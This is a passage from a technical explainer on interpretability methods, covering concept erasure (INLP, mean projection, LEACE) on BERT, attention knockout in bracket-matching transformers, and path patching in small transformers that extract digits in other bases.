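| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

INLP's first classifier uses x₂ − x₁, which equals z. Removing that direction puts all four points on a diagonal line, but the points with z = +1 still have a higher average position along it than those with z = −1. The second round therefore removes the diagonal too, leaving nothing. If the network's output depended only on x₁, INLP would destroy that output by removing x₁, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been using z. Mean projection and LEACE both preserve x₁. LEACE also preserves the part of x₂ that came from x₁, so its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

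### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the BERT experiment with all three erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). They could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so they tested only the other three properties. The table shows word accuracy after each edit, with the matching random control in brackets. Accuracy before the edits was again 94.1%.

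| Property | INLP (random) | Mean projection (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by the method's own standard there was no evidence that BERT used either. This is probably because the random control removed more dimensions than INLP did. For dependency labels, INLP chose 779 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in BERT's activations. INLP's directions partly duplicate one another, so removing them erases fewer dimensions than their number suggests. In the version of the experiment with hidden words, for example, 738 directions removed only 425 independent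 dimensions. Random directions hardly ever duplicate one another, so removing 779 of them erases the activations completely. BERT must then predict the same word every time, which would explain why its accuracy after random removal was only 4.7%.

LEACE and mean projection removed at most 45 directions, and their random controls lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowered accuracy by about 7 points, erasing fine part of speech by 23 and erasing coarse part of speech by 4. Probes trained after the erasure scored at most about 3 points above guessing. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels, accuracy rose to nearly 97% for all three properties, whereas after INLP it reached only 87% for dependency labels. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

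The 2020 conclusion that word prediction depends on part of speech and dependency labels therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller. The loss for dependency labels falls from 87 points to 7. The finding that a probe's accuracy does not indicate a property's importance also holds, though the evidence covers only three properties. Coarse part of speech was the easiest of the three for a probe to detect, and erasing it did the least harm. Nobody has confirmed the 11-point loss for named entities with a gentler eraser. The result for phrase boundaries has less need of a re-run, because even INLP found no loss.

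The choice of eraser matters just as much in larger models. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of several language models and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA-7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that equalises the averages but ignores correlations between dimensions. Random erasure had no effect. Belrose and colleagues interpret these results as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. But in Pythia-12B, LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting by word frequency without any context. Losing part of speech alone seems unlikely to raise the error that much.

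### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasers leave information behind because two groups of activations can have the same average and still differ in other ways. In the BlueDot network, the averages for texts with and without a country are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier was only 49.3% accurate at separating male-associated from female-associated words, but a small neural network was 85.0% accurate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6% after mean projection.

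The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear too, and could recover an erased property in the same way. In *Amnesic Probing*, erasing coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points when the words were visible. The later layers may have recovered the part of speech from nonlinear traces, from the word itself, or from BERT's special marker tokens, which the researchers left unedited. Later layers can also compensate for a removal in other ways, as the experiments on GPT-2 below show.

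Phrase boundaries erased from the last layer are less likely to be recovered, because only the output layer follows it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a stronger eraser, one that removes all nonlinear traces of a property, would also damage other information unless its designers knew in detail how the data was generated.

### Why correlated properties fall together

Even LEACE removes more than the chosen property when that property is correlated with another. Take network B from the traffic-light example, which stores colour and position but outputs only colour. Write red as +1 and green as −1, and top as +1 and bottom as −1. Suppose half the lights are red, and colour and position agree on 90% of them. The average activation is then (0.8, 1) when the top lamp is lit and (−0.8, −1) when the bottom one is. To make these equal, LEACE changes each light's activations as follows:

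(colour, position) → (colour − 0.8 × position, 0)

Before the erasure, the network scored every red light 1. Now it scores an ordinary red light 0.2 and an upside-down one 1.8. Erasing position has weakened the colour signal on ordinary lights, so a little noise could now produce a wrong answer for them. It has also made the output depend on position, which previously had no effect on it.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that INLP has a similar problem. Even when one feature predicts a property perfectly, a classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between the classes will also put weight on a correlated feature if that widens the gap, so INLP removes a mixture of the two features.

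They tested this on classifiers that should not have used the property, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the researchers used INLP to erase information about whether words like "never" and "nobody" were present. Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the data INLP used, the classifier guessed at random after the erasure. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on these words.

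Training a classifier on examples that all share one value of a property does not guarantee that it ignores the property, as the past-tense control dataset showed. But Kumar and colleagues also ran a test with artificial sentences in which they could change the property directly. The classifier had to detect number words, and the property to erase was sentence length. After some rounds of INLP, changing the length affected the classifier's answers more than it had before any erasure.

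The BERT results may partly reflect the same problem, because a word's part of speech is closely tied to its identity. A few very common words account for most occurrences of determiners, so the average activation for determiners must be close to the activation for "the". Erasing the difference between determiners and other words may therefore erase much of what identifies "the". This could explain why the damage was greatest for function words, even with the gentler erasers.

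No linear eraser can avoid the problem entirely when the property is correlated with the label a task requires. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an eraser makes such a property linearly unreadable across the whole dataset, it must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the property readable among examples with the same label. The traffic lights illustrate the second outcome, since 0.2 and 1.8 still distinguish the two kinds of red light.

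They fix this by equalising the averages separately within each task label. Among red lights, top and bottom differ only in the second unit, so this version of LEACE would delete that unit and leave colour alone. To use it in amnesic probing, a researcher would have to know which correlated property to hold fixed, and would need examples that don't follow the correlation.

### Replacing a value instead of erasing it

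Instead of erasing a property, researchers can change its value. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compares the two approaches on BERT. In a sentence like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT has to choose "locks" over "lock". The researchers edited BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number ("boy") and checked whether its representation of the nearby noun's number ("keys") stayed the same. They trained separate validation probes on data where the two numbers were independent, and used them to give each edit two scores.

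Completeness measures whether the edit did what it was meant to do. If the edit replaces singular with plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe now assigns to plural. If the edit erases number, the probe should be undecided, and the score for a property with k values is

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × d(probe's output, equal probabilities)

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Selectivity measures how little the edit disturbs the other property. It is 1 minus the change in the probe's output for the nearby noun, as a fraction of the largest possible change. Reliability combines the two scores as a harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low.

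| Edit to the last layer | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replaces | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

RLACE is another linear erasure method. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations to the side that those classifiers assign to the new value. FGSM, which represents three similar methods, adjusts the activations until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value. Stronger settings made the edits more complete but less selective. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

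Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so erasing number produces activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on. The completeness score may also underrate erasers. Suppose that after an erasure the probe's output is "90% singular" for every sentence. The output no longer depends on the original number, so the erasure has worked as far as this probe can measure, but its completeness is only 0.2. The comparison also did not include mean projection or LEACE.

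Replacement also makes it easier to rule out general damage, regardless of these scores. An edit that merely damages BERT should reduce its accuracy in choosing between "lock" and "locks" to about 50%. With most settings of AlterRep, accuracy fell from 98.6% to almost zero, which means that BERT consistently chose the verb form that matched the new number. General damage would rarely produce that pattern, so this is much better evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than a drop to chance would be.

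The new value can also come from a real sentence. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ran Pythia language models on pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". They replaced the activation's position along one direction with its position in the other sentence:

h′ = h + (h_other·a − h·a) a

where a is the direction, with length 1. A purely dormant direction cannot produce a false positive here, as it can with steering, because its value is the same in both sentences and the replacement changes nothing.

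Across 29 grammatical tasks in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, replacing the value along the difference between the averages typically multiplied the odds of the other sentence's continuation by about 18. Replacing it along a probe's direction multiplied them by about 31, and replacing it along a random direction had almost no effect. Directions trained to change the answer had a far larger effect, but the same training could make the model give arbitrary answers unrelated to grammar. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for this, the probe's direction had the largest effect.

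## Bracket-matching transformers: a removable direction and an indispensable attention link

Erasing a property from BERT's last layer tests whether the output layer depends on it, but an earlier layer may already have used it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on a task where this matters, continuing strings of nested brackets. Removing a readable feature did not hurt the models' performance, but blocking a single attention link destroyed it.

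The main models had two layers, with one attention head in each, and learned strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. (An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention module.) Four harder versions used up to 40 kinds or 18 levels. The string `([]{})` illustrates two of the quantities that such a model might track:

| Bracket read | ( | [ | ] | { | } | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
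| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of the stack | ( | [ | ( | { | ( | none |

Depth is the number of brackets still open. The top of the stack is the most recently opened of these, and the next closing bracket has to match it. Depth alone does not determine which closing bracket is needed, since `([` and `({` both have depth 2 but the first needs `]` and the second needs `}`. Distance is the number of links between two brackets in a tree diagram of the nesting. A matching pair is 2 apart, with one link up to the node that joins them and one link down.

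Sharma and colleagues measured long-distance accuracy, the share of correct closing brackets among pairs at least 10 positions apart. The main models scored between 98.2% and 100%.

### Attention knockout

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector q. It also computes a key k and a value for every position it can look at. The score for source position j, and the weight it receives, are

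sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d  and  weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ)

where d is the length of the key. The second step, called the softmax, makes the weights add up to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

Attention knockout sets one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight zero. If three positions have scores of 6, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. Blocking the first raises the other two to 0.5 each. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to trace how language models recall facts. They point out that it tests where information travels rather than where it is located.

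When a main model with 64 activations per position had to close a bracket, the head in layer 1 (the second of two layers) put at least 98% of its attention on the matching opener. Equal attention to all positions would have given the opener about 1.3%. In the harder versions, blocking this link lowered long-distance accuracy by an average of 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. With the matching link blocked, accuracy was about 5% with 20 kinds of bracket, 3% with 30 and 2% to 3% with 40, roughly what guessing would achieve.

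Blocking the random link is a weak comparison because that link carried almost no attention weight. It shows that masking is harmless in itself, but not that blocking another heavily used link would do less damage. The drop in accuracy to chance is better evidence, since it suggests that the model had no other source of information about the kind of bracket.

Activation patching also pointed to layer 1's attention. Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket to the wrong kind and kept only the strings where this made the model choose the wrong closing bracket. They then copied activations at the closing position from the original run into the altered one. Copying activations from before layer 1's attention recovered essentially none of the right answers, while copying them from just after it recovered all of them.

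The complete recovery was guaranteed, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. No attention follows layer 1, so the rest of the computation at that position depends only on the activations just copied in. The failure before that point does show that information about the bracket's kind had not yet reached that position. But changing an opener's kind doesn't change its depth, so this test could not reveal whether the head uses depth to find the opener.

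### Removing depth and distance

In the main model, a linear probe's predictions of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. The probe did better in the harder versions, explaining 71% to 89% of the variation in depth. Yet when Sharma and colleagues subtracted the probe's depth directions from the residual stream in these versions, the models' accuracy did not fall.

For distance, they removed subspaces of increasing size and compared them with random subspaces of the same size. A subspace of rank *r* consists of all mixtures of *r* independent directions. The main model's residual stream had 64 dimensions.

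| Rank removed | Drop in accuracy, distance subspace | Drop in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The paper concludes that neither depth nor distance is necessary for the model's behaviour. However, as with the first round of INLP, removing a probe's directions may not remove the feature. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this on small networks of several types. One task was to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy only slightly, but a new probe could still read the answer from what was left, so the first removal had shown only that the networks did not depend on that one direction. Running the full INLP procedure eliminated more than three quarters of the accuracy above chance in most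 of the networks, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

Jiang's networks predictably used the quantity that the probe was reading, since they had to output it, whereas the bracket models did not have to output depth. But Sharma and colleagues do not report training a new probe after removing the direction, so the bracket models may still have represented depth.

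Another of their results suggests that removing directions could miss a feature the model uses. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly from the final block's activations, yet removing the probe's directions had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention link. The removal probably left much of the information about the kind of bracket behind, since the output layer gets it from those activations and it must therefore be present and used there. They instead take the result as a sign that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention rather than in its residual stream.

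The evidence on distance is weaker still. The distance probe's correlation was only 0.35, and its squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average. Removing the subspace it found may therefore have removed little information about distance. Sharma and colleagues argue that testing larger subspaces rules out the model using distance in a more spread-out form. But at ranks 16 and 32, the average drop was large and the variation between runs was about as large, so the removal must have done serious damage in some runs.

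### Why random subspaces did more damage

Removing *r* random directions out of 64 removes, on average, *r*/64 of an activation's squared length, which is 3% at rank 2 and 12.5% at rank 8. The loss affects all the information in the activation, including the bracket type that the output layer needs. The distance directions, however, were chosen to predict distance and may contain little information about bracket type.

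If an activation had 62 dimensions for the kind of bracket and 2 for distance, removing the distance dimensions would leave the kind of bracket intact. A random pair of directions would lie almost entirely within the other 62. Removal also sets the activation's position along each removed direction to zero instead of its usual value. If that value is far from zero, this shifts every activation the same way and could favour some brackets over others.

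In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found the same pattern in BERT. Changing activations within an eight-dimensional subspace that encodes grammatical number did not harm the prediction of words that have no number. The same kind of change in random eight-dimensional subspaces raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8 on average.

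Equal rank therefore does not make the comparison fair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a random subspace of the same rank may carry a different share of the activations from the subspace under study. In the bracket models, the gap suggests that the small distance subspaces contained less of what the output layer needs than random ones did, but it does not show whether attention had used distance earlier.

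### How depth helps to find the opener

A well-known method for matching brackets uses two attention layers and requires tracking depth. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed such a network by hand in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. The first layer attends to all the brackets so far and computes the depth by counting openers as +1 and closers as −1. The second layer attends to the most recent opener at the current depth. After `([]`, for example, the depth is 1. The square opener was at depth 2 and the round one at depth 1, so the head picks the round one.

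Trained models seem to do something similar. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer, one-head transformers on the same kind of strings, with 20 kinds of bracket and 10 levels. In the second layer, queries and keys for the same depth were close together. When the models made mistakes on strings nested deeper than those in training, the head often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, as we would expect if it was searching by depth.

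In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tested the connection by removing the probes' directions only from the queries and keys of layer 1, rather than from the residual stream. The weight on the matching opener fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused a large drop. Keeping only these directions was harmful too, so the head needs other information. The researchers say that attention probably uses the readable geometry.

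This experiment also has weaknesses. It measured attention weights instead of accuracy, and the paper reports no random control, although random subspaces had done great damage elsewhere in the model. A regression that predicts depth gives only one direction, so subspaces this large presumably came from the distance probe. The case that the head uses depth therefore rests partly on Friedman and colleagues' models and on how natural a solution the method is.

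### Where the feature is removed

The hand-designed network shows how a feature can be essential and still look unused. Suppose the network has read `([]` and must close the remaining bracket, and that the head picks the most recent opener of any kind when it has no information about depth.

| Intervention | Opener the head selects | Closing bracket predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | ( | ) |
| Remove depth before layer 1's attention | [ | ] |
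| Remove depth from layer 1's queries and keys | [ | ] |
| Remove depth after layer 1's attention | ( | ) |

In the last row, the head has already used depth to fetch the round bracket, so removing it no longer matters.

This may be what happened in the bracket models. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the final block, which comes after layer 1's attention, and they appear to have removed the directions there too. If so, we would expect no effect whether or not the attention had used depth.

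The paper's headline claim, that depth is readable but not causally used, is therefore too broad. The evidence supports only the claim that accuracy did not depend on the removed directions at the point where they were removed. A better test would change the depth in layer 1's queries, for example from 1 to 2, and leave everything else alone. If the head then selected an opener at depth 2 and the model predicted the matching closing bracket, this would show that the model uses depth.

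The place of an intervention matters in larger models too. Hao and Linzen found directions for grammatical number in BERT's activations at the subject of a sentence. Reversing the activations along these directions in layers 10 to 12 had no effect on the verb. But when they found the directions at the verb's position, the same operation in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%, which means BERT nearly always chose the wrong form. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) helps explain the difference. BERT uses separate subspaces for noun number and verb number, and the information passes from one to the other between layers 3 and 8.

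The layer where a feature is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where removing it does the most damage. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to report bracket depth. A probe read depth best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction hurt performance most at layer 7, by about 30 percentage points.

A small difference in where an intervention is applied can change what it removes. GPT-2 joins the outputs of its attention heads end to end, then mixes them with a single matrix. Setting one head's section to zero before the mixing removes that head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) explains that zeroing the same section after the mixing does not remove the head, because each section then contains contributions from all the heads. The paper found this mistake in existing code.

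### Subject-verb agreement and other solutions

Sharma and colleagues repeated the study with artificial English sentences. Each had one subject followed by up to three phrases containing other singular or plural nouns. The model then had to choose a verb form that agreed with the subject. All four training runs used the same architecture as before and reached at least 99.2% accuracy.

In three of the runs, blocking the attention link from the verb's position to the subject in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth run also used layer 0, and only blocking the link in both layers made its accuracy collapse. As before, patching located the decisive step in layer 1's attention.

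The paper says that its finding of readable but unnecessary features also recurred, but the evidence is thin. Subject number was readable with at least 99% accuracy, but the task requires it. A probe for the other feature, the number of intervening nouns, failed badly on sentences unlike its training sentences, and the paper reports no experiment that removed the feature.

The indispensable link does not appear in every network that solves the bracket task, either. Another training run reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve the task even if its second layer attends equally to every bracket. The contributions of each matched pair cancel, leaving only those of the brackets still open. No single link would be indispensable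 in such a network. The paper also reports that ordinary training usually produced accurate models whose attention did not single out the most recent bracket still open.

Sharma and colleagues note that all their models had two layers and one head per layer, so the results may not hold for larger ones. They also note that both tasks depend on retrieving information from a single earlier position, which favours a solution with one crucial link. They expect that tasks combining several pieces of information might show a weaker contrast. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) provides some evidence of a similar route in a larger model. In that model, information about the subject reached the last position through attention at layer 13, where one head wrote the subject's number along a single direction.

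## Extracting digits in another base: what travels along one path

Blocking an attention link, as Sharma and colleagues did in their bracket models, can show that a network needs something the link carries, but not what that is. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied what one link carries in small transformers that convert numbers to other bases. They used a form of path patching, which changes what one part of a network receives from another and leaves its other inputs alone. At one position, a probe could read an intermediate result of the calculation, but patching showed that the output depended on only a much simpler piece of information from that position.

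### Patching one path instead of a whole activation

Many later components can read the same activation. Ordinary activation patching replaces it for all of them at once, so it measures their combined effect on the output. Path patching replaces it for one of them and leaves it unchanged for the others.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a two-layer network. The first layer adds f₀(x) to its input x, giving A = x + f₀(x). The second adds f₁(A) to A, giving the output f₁(A) + A. So f₀(x) reaches the output by two paths, one through f₁ and one that skips it.

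Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. When x is 1, f₀ gives 2, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. When x is 2, f₀ gives 4. We can insert this 4 into the run on x = 1 in three ways:

| Where the 4 replaces the 2 | f₁(A) | A, added directly | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| On both paths (activation patching) | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Only on the path through f₁ | 25 | 3 | 28 |
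| Only on the path that skips f₁ | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Patching the whole activation raises the output by 18, of which 16 comes through f₁ and 2 directly. If f₁ did not use what f₀ wrote, patching f₀ or f₁ separately could still change the output. Only patching the path between them would show that f₁ does not use f₀.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace how GPT-2 chooses a name to complete a sentence. To measure what one attention head sends directly to a later one, they did the following:

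1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again, but take the sending head's output from the other sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query, key or value that the receiving head now computes.
3. Run the original once more with that recorded value in the receiving head, recompute everything after it, and measure how the answer changes.

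Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that does not hold them fixed, so its scores include effects that pass through other heads and do not show that two heads communicate directly.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to test whole explanations. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the token marked "N" and copies it. The researchers tested this explanation in a two-layer model by sending the original input only through the paths it requires and other text through the later heads' remaining paths. The explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the later heads' effect on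 the model's prediction error. Allowing more paths, including ones that carry several recent tokens instead of one, raised this to 73.5%.

The donor, the input that supplies the replacement value, determines what a patch tests. In another experiment, GPT-2 continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to one attention head's input lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing the head's activation with its value from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may therefore help the model recognise that the previous token is a number, whichever number it is, and a donor that also contains a number would preserve that information.

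### Digit D of N in base B

Darade and Thorat's networks receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, which counts from the right and starts at 0. They have to return the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so both of its digits are 15. The formula gives the same result:

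| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder after dividing by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The digit requested in the last row is beyond the end of the number, so the answer is 0. The network writes every answer as two decimal digits, here 15, 15 and 00.

They trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out of training.

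A network might follow the formula, computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder, with each result passing to the next stage.

### Intermediate results that a probe can read

In the tests, the prompt gave N, then B, then D, and the answer followed. The position holding D could therefore collect information about N and B through attention. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes at every position and layer to predict each quantity in the formula. They also fitted a linear regression to the raw numbers N, B and D, to see how well a probe could do without a network. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains.

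| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² of probe | R² from raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / B^D, rounded down | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results fit the staged calculation well, with the intermediate results readable early and the answer readable late. But much of this information was also readable in untrained networks with the same architecture. To measure what training added, Darade and Thorat calculated

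share of the gap closed = (R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)

For B^D at D's position, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained R² and 1 at layer 0. For the quotient N / B^D, the most it closed was about 33%, at layer 6. If the untrained R² were 0.90, for example, closing a third of the gap would raise it only to 0.933.

An R² of 0.96 is also weaker evidence of division than it seems. When D is 0, the quotient is N, and for higher positions it is usually much smaller. Guessing N when D is 0, and 0 otherwise, would give an R² of about 0.995 across all the base-16 questions in the study's range, without using the base. The same guess would do much worse in base 2. Probing only the questions where D is at least 1 would better test whether the network had divided by anything.

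### Blocking the link from D to the output

Darade and Thorat next used attention knockout to stop the output positions from reading D's position. They blocked progressively more layers, starting from either end of the network.

| Layers blocked, starting from the first | Accuracy | Layers blocked, starting from the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% | 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 0 to 1 | 73.08% | 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
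| 0 to 2 | 55.85% | 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% | All | 32.06% |

The output depends on this link, especially at layer 1, where attention reads what layer 0 wrote at D's position. The 32% accuracy that remains when every layer is blocked may be mostly guessing. In base 16, always answering 00 would be right about 30% of the time, because many questions are about a digit beyond the end of the number.

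The early reading weakly suggests that the output uses D itself, since the quotient is easiest to read a little later. But the quotient was already highly readable in the earliest layers, so the timing is not conclusive.

More blocking would also not show whether the link carries only D or the quotient. Blocking the link deprives the output of whichever one it carries, so the network fails in both cases.

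### Donors that differ in one number

To find out what the link carries, Darade and Thorat replaced its contents instead of removing them. An output position gets information from D's position through the key and value vectors computed there. They ran the network on a second prompt, the donor, and saved these vectors. They then reran the original prompt and gave the output positions the donor's vectors for D's position, leaving the activations at D's position unchanged.

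They first did this at layer 1 only, with donors that had the same N and B but a different D. The networks gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the original answer 25.11% of the time. The rate for the donor's answer ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks. This early link therefore strongly influences the answer, but later layers also matter.

The decisive experiment replaced the vectors at every layer with vectors from three kinds of donor prompt, each differing from the original prompt in only one number. It used only prompts that the network had answered correctly, and donors with a different right answer.

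Suppose the original prompt is N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, so the answer is 15. The table shows what we would expect from three possible donors and what happened across all prompts of each kind.

| Change in the donor | Donor's quotient | Answer if the link carries the quotient | Answer if it carries only D | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 6.25 | 6 | 15 | 100% kept the original answer |
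| B = 10 | 25.5 | 9 | 15 | 100% kept the original answer |
| D = 2 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 | 99.84% switched to the donor's answer |

In the second row, the expected answer is 9 because the output positions could still read B = 16 from elsewhere in the prompt, and 25 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 16.

Changing N or B in the donor changed no answers, though it should have changed many if the output relied on a quotient from D's position. The third donor shows that the patch works, which needed checking because an ineffective patch would also have changed no answers.

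So the quotient is readable at D's position, but the answer does not depend on it there. D's position is the last one before the output positions in these prompts, so the quotient could not have travelled through another part of the prompt. The key and value vectors may still contain information about N and B that the output positions do not use. The study also counted complete answers, so it would have missed a slight change in the network's confidence that did not change any digits.

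The network may send D alone because of how it was trained. Darade and Thorat presented N, B and D in all six possible orders during training, and each position in this kind of transformer can attend only to itself and earlier ones. D's position could therefore contain information about both N and B only when D came last, which happened in two of the six orders. Sending the quotient from D's position would have worked only in those two, while sending D alone works in all six. A network trained with D always at the end might learn a different method.

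Training made the quotient at D's position more readable, even if nothing uses it. Darade and Thorat suggest that this could be a side effect of sharing weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output positions may also run at D's position, where it serves no purpose.

### The sparse circuit search

The network could still have combined N and B somewhere else before the output. Darade and Thorat checked for this by searching for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do most of the task without the other connections.

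They started from the output positions and worked backward. For each earlier position, they blocked attention to it at layer 0, then at layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept the link if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points, and included further layers if blocking those lowered accuracy enough beyond that. They then looked for the links that fed the position they had just added.

The resulting circuits kept about 28% of the possible links between positions, or 20% counting each layer separately. With all the other links blocked, the networks answered 93.4% of the test questions correctly.

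N, B and D mostly reached the output positions by separate routes. Another link ran from the first output position to the second. Of the 18 links between positions in the circuits, 17 appeared in all three networks. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds in each network and found no stable link that brought N, B and D together before the output.

This supports the idea that the network combines them late, but the search recorded only which links the network needed. The donor experiment tested what a link carried, but only for the link from D. The circuits also lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy, so some of the discarded links must have mattered on some questions.

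The calculation at the output positions remains largely unexplained, since Darade and Thorat did not break it down into steps. The network may still compute the quotient there, because their result rules out only D's position as its source.

### A circuit that works need not be the only one

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a majority vote to explain why a sufficient set of paths may be incomplete. Suppose five components always give the same output and the network follows the majority. Any three are enough to determine the answer, so ten different three-component circuits work perfectly, but each leaves out two components that also contribute to the vote. Removing any one component would not change the answer, so a search that removes one component at a time and looks for damage would find nothing at first.

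Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could choose the right name to complete a sentence, then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit used about 4% of the model's connections and was 100% accurate with all the others set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the connections in either.

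Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many ways the model can do the task. But a circuit that works in isolation may not be one the full model normally uses. When they removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. A circuit may therefore work only when the search has also switched off the connections that would interfere with it.

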